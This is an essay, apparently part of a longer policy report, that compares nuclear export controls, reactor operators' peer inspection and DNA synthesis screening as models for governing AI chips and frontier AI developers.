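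Chips are more like satellites than encryption, since chips and satellites are both physical goods from a few manufacturers. But chips are small and numerous enough to smuggle, and satellites are not. China also has worse alternatives than Arabsat had, because Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet the quantity requirement of the foreign availability test.

Nvidia's lost sales in China should be interpreted as cautiously as the satellite figures, because market share can fall for several reasons. Nvidia could afford to make separate chips for China, whereas many software companies found a second version too expensive, so their American users were also limited to 40-bit encryption.

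A fixed technical limit also becomes stricter over time. A 40-bit encryption key gave some protection in 1992 but almost none by 1998, because computers had become faster, so following the same rule meant giving up more security. Faster chips have a similar effect on US limits on processing power, which will cover more and more ordinary products unless officials keep raising them.

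## Nuclear exports: from competing suppliers to common conditions

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share previously secret nuclear technology for civilian use. The plan, known as Atoms for Peace, grew into a bargain in which a country could have reactors and fuel if it let outsiders check that it wasn't making bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does the checking, opened in 1957.

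Nuclear exports began before international inspectors were ready. In the mid-1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS without nuclear safeguards, partly because the IAEA did not exist yet, according to Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended the bargain to every country that joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, and other members promised to help them develop it. The five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. France, one of the five, did not join until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

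### How inspectors notice missing material

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much soon enough for other governments to react. It works in four steps:

1. The country declares its nuclear plants, their designs and the material in each one, and reports every later delivery and shipment.
2. The IAEA checks that the figures add up. If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If it has 247 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for.
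3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure the contents again.
4. Inspectors visit, compare the plant's records with the declaration, and measure a random sample of items.

Sampling works better than one might expect. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the owner has swapped four of them for dummies. An inspector who measures 30 cans will miss all four dummies with a probability of

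70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 ≈ 0.23

The inspector therefore has a 77% chance of catching the owner. Measuring 50 cans raises this to 94%.

Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but once the fuel is dissolved they have to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has some error. A large plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can reduce the problem by balancing the accounts more often and monitoring the pipes, but not eliminate it.

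Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the useful isotope, in uranium. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, bomb material. A country with either kind of plant could follow the rules for years, then expel the inspectors and build a weapon quickly.

### Selling the fuel plant with the reactor

On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, which used heavy water from the United States.

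American companies were then losing their dominance of the reactor export market. According to GAO, they had won about 85% of the available export orders up to 1972 but only 42% in the next few years, with France and West Germany as their main rivals. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, President Ford (1976) conceded that one country alone could no longer control the spread of reprocessing.

West Germany's largest sale came in June 1975, when it agreed to build eight power reactors in Brazil over 15 years, in a deal worth about 12 billion marks. It also promised enrichment and reprocessing technology. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) finds that the promised technology transfer was a central advantage over the French and American offers. The West German government also had domestic reasons for the deal, since it expected the programme to create more than 100,000 jobs.

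The Wilson Center explains that Brazil wanted its own fuel plants because it no longer trusted the United States to supply fuel. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, was suspicious because the United States had more than fifty reactors but no working reprocessing plant, and he found it hard to see why Brazil needed one.

The United States had asked West Germany to delay the contract until suppliers could agree on common rules. West Germany answered in March 1975 that agreement looked unlikely and that "the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" ruled out further delay, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger did not press much harder, in part because he feared that if the Germans withdrew, "Paris would step in". This closely resembles the two-firm game with a low L, because a supplier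 that held back would lose the order and Brazil would get the plant anyway.

One limit that did hold was on gas centrifuges, the best enrichment machines. Brazil wanted them, but West Germany owned the technology jointly with Britain and the Netherlands through a consortium called Urenco, and its partners refused. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental method that one of its negotiators considered too inefficient to misuse easily. According to Bandarra, that judgment proved wrong in South Africa, which had licensed the nozzle technology and went on to make nuclear explosives.

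France had a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant at Chashma and had negotiated the sale of another to South Korea. The Korean sale collapsed first, after American pressure that Canada and France supported (History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

### What the suppliers agreed in London

Kissinger wanted a small, secret meeting of the main suppliers. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union accepted, but West Germany would come only if France did. France had refused to sign the NPT and did not want to look like a member of a cartel. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the assurances that persuaded France to join: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential.

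Seven governments, including Japan's, first met in London in April 1975. By November they had agreed on most of a text. A supplier would sell items on a "trigger list" only if the buyer promised not to use them for any nuclear explosive, guarded them against theft, accepted IAEA inspection of them and asked before passing them on. Suppliers would also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

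The main dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear programme the IAEA should inspect. Full-scope safeguards require a buyer to open all its nuclear plants to inspection, including any it built itself. Without full-scope safeguards, the IAEA inspects only what the supplier sold and the material made with it.

| Government | What it wanted | What it accepted in 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Full-scope inspection, and a compulsory role for suppliers in running sensitive plants | Inspection of supplied items, and a voluntary role for suppliers |
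| Canada | Full-scope inspection | A promise to consider it later |
| France | To judge each sale separately, with no link to the NPT | Common conditions on every sale |
| West Germany | To keep its contract with Brazil | Restraint in future sensitive sales |

Britain also favoured full-scope inspection, but wanted rules that would not interfere with its own weapons programme or burden its industry. The Soviet Union had to take part in a group otherwise made up of the United States and its allies.

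The rule against reopening contracts did not affect the two most worrying sales, so governments fought over them separately. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan. Canada ended nuclear exports and technical help to the country, while Britain kept quiet in public and let the other two lead (*Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), a British file from 1977). The Press' *French nuclear decision* (1976) reports that in December 1976 France stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers and promised fuel to countries that bought its reactors. The Pakistani contract apparently stood. West Germany announced a similar halt to new sales the following June.

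France withdrew from Chashma in 1978 but refused to say so publicly, because President Giscard d'Estaing's Gaullist critics would have accused him of giving in to Washington. The Americans needed a clear statement before they could ask Congress to restore aid to Pakistan. A senior American official nevertheless advised keeping a "low profile" to spare Giscard embarrassment (Dawn). France also hoped that selling Mirage jets to Pakistan would answer complaints about lost business, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

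West Germany kept its contract with Brazil despite heavy pressure from President Carter. The Dutch held up the enriched uranium that Brazil needed in the meantime, which led Brazil in 1978 to accept a special arrangement for storing its plutonium. By 2020 only one of the eight reactors was running, and nobody had shown that the jet-nozzle enrichment process could work commercially.

The suppliers stopped competing by offering reprocessing plants within about three years of India's nuclear test. They had only a few contracts to give up, and each could see whether the others were signing new ones.

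### Why full inspection took until 1992

In September 1977 the group, by then 15 countries, agreed to publish its guidelines, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. The secrecy had added to suspicion in poorer countries that the suppliers were a cartel. Publication also let exporters read the rules they were supposed to follow.

The full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years. Stewart, who used British archives, mostly blames France. Requiring full-scope inspection would have imposed the NPT's terms on buyers that, like France, had refused to sign it. West Germany also opposed this requirement. Carter cared most about reprocessing, and moved that argument into a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the question of inspection.

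The United States went ahead alone with its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made full-scope inspection a condition of American exports. The law also gave Washington more say over what foreigners did with fuel it had already sold them. This met "bitter" opposition in Western Europe (National Security Archive's *Observations on Our Differences With the West Europeans Over Non-Proliferation*). France and Britain earned money by reprocessing US-supplied fuel from Japan, and feared Washington would obstruct them.

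In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, and France decided to join the NPT. With France inside the treaty, full-scope inspection no longer conflicted with any member's principles or threatened trade between members. The suppliers made it a condition of export in Warsaw in April 1992, although they could still honour existing contracts. Most of them had already adopted some version of the condition at home, so the agreement required little change from them.

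### What the rules missed

Pakistan got its bomb mainly by another route. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands, went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs. His agents then bought ordinary industrial parts in Europe, including inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and have many uses in factories. Suppliers did not need a licence to sell these parts because the trigger list covered only specialised nuclear equipment.

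Britain had signs of this as early as 1976, according to Stewart, but did not ban the export of such inverters until late 1978. A British trade official had doubted that a ban would work and worried about its effect on other exports. Because the suppliers' group was not meeting, Britain and the United States approached governments one by one. The Americans alone sent about 300 protests in three years. A West German diplomat assured them that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a lot there. The suppliers adopted a dual-use list only in 1992.

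Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It had some of the parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group. American and British intelligence exposed the sales in 2003. IAEA accounting had little chance of exposing them because it can only check declared material.

Iraq exploited the same weakness. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. One of their methods dated from the 1940s, and suppliers had thought it too old to worry about. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take dust samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Each country decides whether to accept the protocol.

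Good measurement can expose a false declaration, as it did in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA chemists analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. Other governments could not agree on a way to stop North Korea, which refused further access, eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from full-scope inspection. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, keep the military ones closed and continue its pause in testing. The United States had pushed hard for the exemption because it wanted an ally against China and reactor sales. As supporters said, inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, but India also got most of the benefits of the NPT without joining, 34 years after its nuclear test had led to the group's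 creation. Several smaller members objected and then gave way, although any of them could have blocked the decision.

Other suppliers have stretched the exemption for old contracts that France demanded in 1975. In the 1990s Russia agreed to build reactors in India, citing a Soviet agreement from 1988. China joined the group in 2004 and has since sold Pakistan several more reactors, saying that an earlier agreement covered the first of them. Both buyers already had bombs, and the IAEA inspects these reactors, but the sales make it harder to require other countries to accept full inspection before they can buy.

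### American reactor operators inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American power companies believed that another accident anywhere in the country could close all their reactors. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other power companies. The team watches the staff at work for a couple of weeks and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but announces them at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, which embarrasses those with the worst ratings. Money is also at stake. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings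 when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay if the damages from an accident at any American reactor exceed its owner's insurance.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators *Hostages of Each Other* in his 1994 book. In terms of the two-firm game, their L was large because the public did not distinguish careful nuclear companies from careless ones. Each company therefore had a reason to inspect the others and to put up with being inspected.

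Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s, but INPO can't take all the credit because the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had also become much stricter. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the board, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when a regulator could shut the plant. Neither body noticed in time that acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found a deep hole in 2002.

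INPO also had an advantage that most industries lack, because American power companies were regional monopolies in 1979. An engineer from an Ohio company could study a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help the Ohio company take the plant's customers.

### An IAEA for AI?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The most detailed version of the idea is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which proposes an international agency that would check how each country regulates its frontier developers. Under a separate treaty, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. To find secret training runs, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be running unreported work.

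This copies the Atoms for Peace bargain, with chips in place of reactors. Belfield argues that chip suppliers would be easier to organise than nuclear suppliers were. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He concedes that the case weakens if developers learn to train good models with much less computing power or across scattered sites. He also hoped to build on the AI summits and the national safety institutes, which have since lost much of their common purpose.

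An AI equivalent of INPO would need less diplomacy. The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. It does not inspect or rate its members. Unlike the power companies of 1979, AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer would learn valuable secrets during an inspection. Professional auditors could solve that problem, but developers would then feel less pressure from their peers.

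Material accounting would not work for model weights, because a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing. Chips are more like plutonium, since inspectors can count them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide because it would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the computing power needed halved every year, about 1,000 chips would be enough after five years.

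AI inspectors would also have trouble measuring a model's capabilities. Nuclear inspectors can use a detector to distinguish plutonium from lead without relying on the owner's word, but a model that fails a hacking test might pass with better tools or more time.

The hardest part of negotiating a chip treaty may be finding something to offer. Buyers accepted nuclear inspection because they wanted reactors, and France joined the London group after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. A chip treaty would need China, but the United States now refuses to sell China its best chips. The United States would have to relax those controls to have anything to trade, and the offer will be worth less to China as Huawei's chips improve.

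## Screening of made-to-order DNA: a voluntary standard under price competition

A biologist can order a gene by typing its sequence, a string of letters representing the DNA's chemical units, into a company's website, and receive the DNA by post. Most customers want to study cells or develop medicines. But researchers have rebuilt several dangerous viruses from synthetic DNA, starting with poliovirus in 2002, so many suppliers screen their orders and customers. Few laws require screening, and suppliers compete hard on price.

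### What screening involves

Screening usually has four steps:

1. The company confirms who the customer is and looks for warning signs.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a close match, a biologist decides whether it matters. Harmful and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes, so false alarms are common.
4. If it does matter, the company asks what the DNA is for. It then fills the order, or refuses it and may tell the police.

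*Double-Edged DNA*, Jonathan Tucker's 2010 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an order that a Japanese government laboratory placed in July 2009 with Blue Heron, an American supplier. The order was for about 30% of the genome of a newly discovered haemorrhagic fever virus. Blue Heron's staff concluded that the laboratory was legitimate and probably wanted to make a vaccine, so they filled it. The company had flagged many orders by then, but had never found a customer who meant harm.

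### What a careful firm pays

Some suppliers charge 7 to 9 cents per letter of DNA, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), so a gene of 1,000 letters costs $70 to $90. If a biologist who costs the supplier $80 an hour spends half an hour reviewing a flagged order, the review costs $40, about half the price of the gene.

But few orders need a biologist's review. Tucker estimated that about 1% of the market involves pathogen sequences. If the biologist reviews one order in 100, the cost averages 40 cents an order, or about 0.5% of the price. If false alarms raise the number reviewed to one in ten, the cost averages $4 an order, or 5%.

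Tucker concluded that screening was too cheap for a company to gain a price advantage by skipping it, and that companies therefore didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. Gammack, who runs a company that screens, disagrees in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a supplier that skips it "may win the order".

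Both can be right, because Tucker was thinking of the average order and Gammack of the flagged one. Costs have also shifted since 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that expert review has become a larger share of suppliers' costs as the price of DNA has fallen. Free screening software has made automated screening cheaper, which helps small companies most.

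### The standards war of 2009

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of the smallpox virus's genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The story embarrassed the industry. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and faded away.

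Five German companies had formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed not to compete on security and drafted a code under which a human expert would assess each match found in screening. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, without expert review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

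Critics pointed out that the cheaper standard would catch less than many companies' existing methods did, and its sponsors withdrew it by September. In November the IASB finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. IASB members and a Shanghai company, Generay, adopted the code, but the biggest suppliers did not. *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quotes John Mulligan of Blue Heron as saying that companies might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing".

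He was right. About two weeks later, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, Geneart, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol. It too required an expert to review matches, although two of the five companies had just tried to do without experts. Members also had to refuse suspicious orders and keep records for eight years.

The two standards differed mainly in who controlled them. Any company could help write the IASB's code, but the five large suppliers wrote theirs in secret, and smaller companies worried that they would have no say in later changes. Blue Heron and Geneart objected that the IASB would leave technical decisions to an expert group that didn't answer to the companies.

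Large customers were part of the reason the cheaper standard didn't win. The drug company AstraZeneca already required its suppliers to screen, and universities and other drug companies had little reason to risk their reputations to save a few cents. The suppliers also expected government rules and wanted to show that they could manage without them.

The government's first draft guidance, published that same month, advised companies to look for pathogens and toxins on official lists, which was less than many already did. Tucker reports a warning at a scientific workshop that companies would adopt the weaker method to stay competitive. The final guidance of 2010 kept this weaker method, but the IGSC's protocol remained broader, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily.

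### From advice to a condition of funding

| Date | Measure | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2010 | US guidance | Nobody | Revised in 2023 |
| October 2023 | Revised US guidance | Nobody | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | US framework | Buyers with federal research money | Replaced |
| October 2024 | UK guidance | Nobody | Voluntary |
| December 2025 | Proposed EU Biotech Act | All suppliers in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
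| January 2026 | US Senate bill, S. 3741 | Suppliers, whoever their customers are | Not passed |
| November 2026 | US national policy | Buyers with federal research money | In force by stages until October 2027 |

The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA. The 2023 version added other kinds of DNA and RNA, shorter sequences, and benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. It included advice for customers as well as suppliers.

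The 2024 framework came out of President Biden's order on AI, because officials feared that AI would help people design dangerous sequences. It would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they were following it. This requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

They took 18 months, during which suppliers couldn't tell what they would have to do. As late as 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the old framework's stricter second stage would begin on 13 October and that the government had not issued its promised guidance.

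The replacement came out on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stronger condition. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to use screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on their own declarations. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the software hasn't cleared, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

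The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other criticisms from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

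Only legislation can reach everyone else. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that S. 3741, introduced by Republican Tom Cotton with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department require all gene suppliers to screen. Organisations could be fined up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before the new Congress meets in January.

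The bills have unusual support. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Compulsory screening would cost the AI companies nothing and make their models' mistakes less dangerous. The manufacturers would have to pay for screening, but so would the rivals who now undercut them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost more easily, so the rules could also protect them from new competitors.

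The European proposal is tougher than anything in force in the United States. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. China has no national screening rules, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke have joined the IGSC.

### Who screens, and how well?

In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, IGSC's five founders claimed to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity in 2009. This self-reported figure is a poor guide to how many suppliers screen, which matters because someone with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, however small. Tucker counted about 50 companies at the time, so the five founders were only about a tenth of the suppliers.

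There is no reliable current figure for how many DNA suppliers screen their orders. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on the problem, wants more than 80% of companies to be screening by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

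Membership of the consortium is weak evidence of good screening. When a company joins, it has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody has to test it again. As early as 2010, the IASB considered testing its members with fake orders. The Biden administration ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening, but the department hadn't produced them when Trump revoked the order.

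In the best-known independent test, in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test shows that a supplier can have a screening system, and sincerely believe it works, without catching the orders it is supposed to catch. It doesn't show that the 36 suppliers would have enabled an attack, because none of the pieces was dangerous by itself and making a virus takes laboratory skill that many people don't have.

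Publishing the results of such tests would tell customers and competitors which suppliers failed, which they would like to know, but it would also tell criminals. Monrad and colleagues want enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily identify a weak supplier. The government can keep the details of a failure private, but a list of certified suppliers will still reveal who isn't on it.

### AI-designed proteins

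Screening software mostly checks for resemblance to known proteins of concern, but AI can now design proteins that resemble them less and may do the same thing. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, reported in *Science* that four screening programs missed many such designs. The team had used AI tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and run the corresponding DNA sequences through the programs.

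The team then worked with the software's makers to repair the programs before publishing anything, much as security researchers do with a software flaw. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions, including those the repaired programs still missed, would have been harmful.

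The repair was quick because many suppliers use the same few screening programs, but it benefits only suppliers that use one of these programs and keep it updated. Mehta and Hopkins want standards that measure what a program can detect instead of prescribing a list, since regulators can update a test as design tools improve.

### Did purchasing conditions do more than pledges?

Under the voluntary pledges, the largest suppliers chose the more expensive standard and kept it, even though price competition was intense and an attack would mostly have harmed outsiders. This counts only partly against the prediction that firms cut corners when others bear the risk, because a disaster traced to one supplier would have hurt them all and screening added little to the cost of an average order. The pledges worked least well on small suppliers and on the quality of screening, which customers couldn't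 see.

A purchasing condition can reach some of those small suppliers. By one estimate, in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30 to 40%. If funded customers spend as much as others, the condition covers

0.75 × 30% ≈ 23% to 0.75 × 40% = 30%

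of the world market. Few suppliers could comfortably give that up, including foreign ones. But a supplier could screen its federally funded customers' orders and skip the rest. NTI says nothing in the new policy prevents this. Running the software on every order costs almost nothing, so suppliers will probably do that much, but they would save money by not having an expert review private customers' matches.

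There is little evidence yet of what such conditions achieve. The 2024 framework led the IGSC to revise its protocol that September, which shows that suppliers took it seriously. The condition had been in force for nine days when Trump ordered its revision. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that Congress should write the condition into law because such reversals weaken the incentive to invest in screening. A supplier that hired biologists to meet the April 2025 deadline would have spent more than rivals that waited.

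Pledges have achieved more than the purchasing condition so far, mainly because they have had 17 years and the condition has hardly begun. The new policy should do better on quality, because NIST will check the screening itself. The results to watch are those of small suppliers after October 2027.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers' safety frameworks are about where DNA screening was in 2010, when several companies had similar written rules and nobody outside checked them. AI safeguards are also harder to sustain, because screening delays a small share of a DNA supplier's orders, while a safety problem can delay an AI developer's whole product for months.

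A government could still refuse to buy from developers whose safeguards fail an outside test. It could also apply the condition to everyone it funds, as the DNA policy does, so a university that used an uncertified model would risk its grants. This would cover many more sales than the government's own contracts, which matter little to a company like Anthropic. Banks and insurers could add their own conditions, as AstraZeneca did. But the government would have to want the safeguards, and the Pentagon used its buying power to get some removed. A purchasing condition also wouldn't do much about an open-weight model that people can download for free.

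The test order is easier to copy for AI. An evaluator could open ordinary accounts with several AI developers, make the same dangerous requests of each and compare the responses. The evaluator would need the developers' consent or legal protection, since their terms of service forbid such requests, but wouldn't need access to model weights or training methods. A developer that didn't know which accounts were tests would have to apply its safeguards to all of them.
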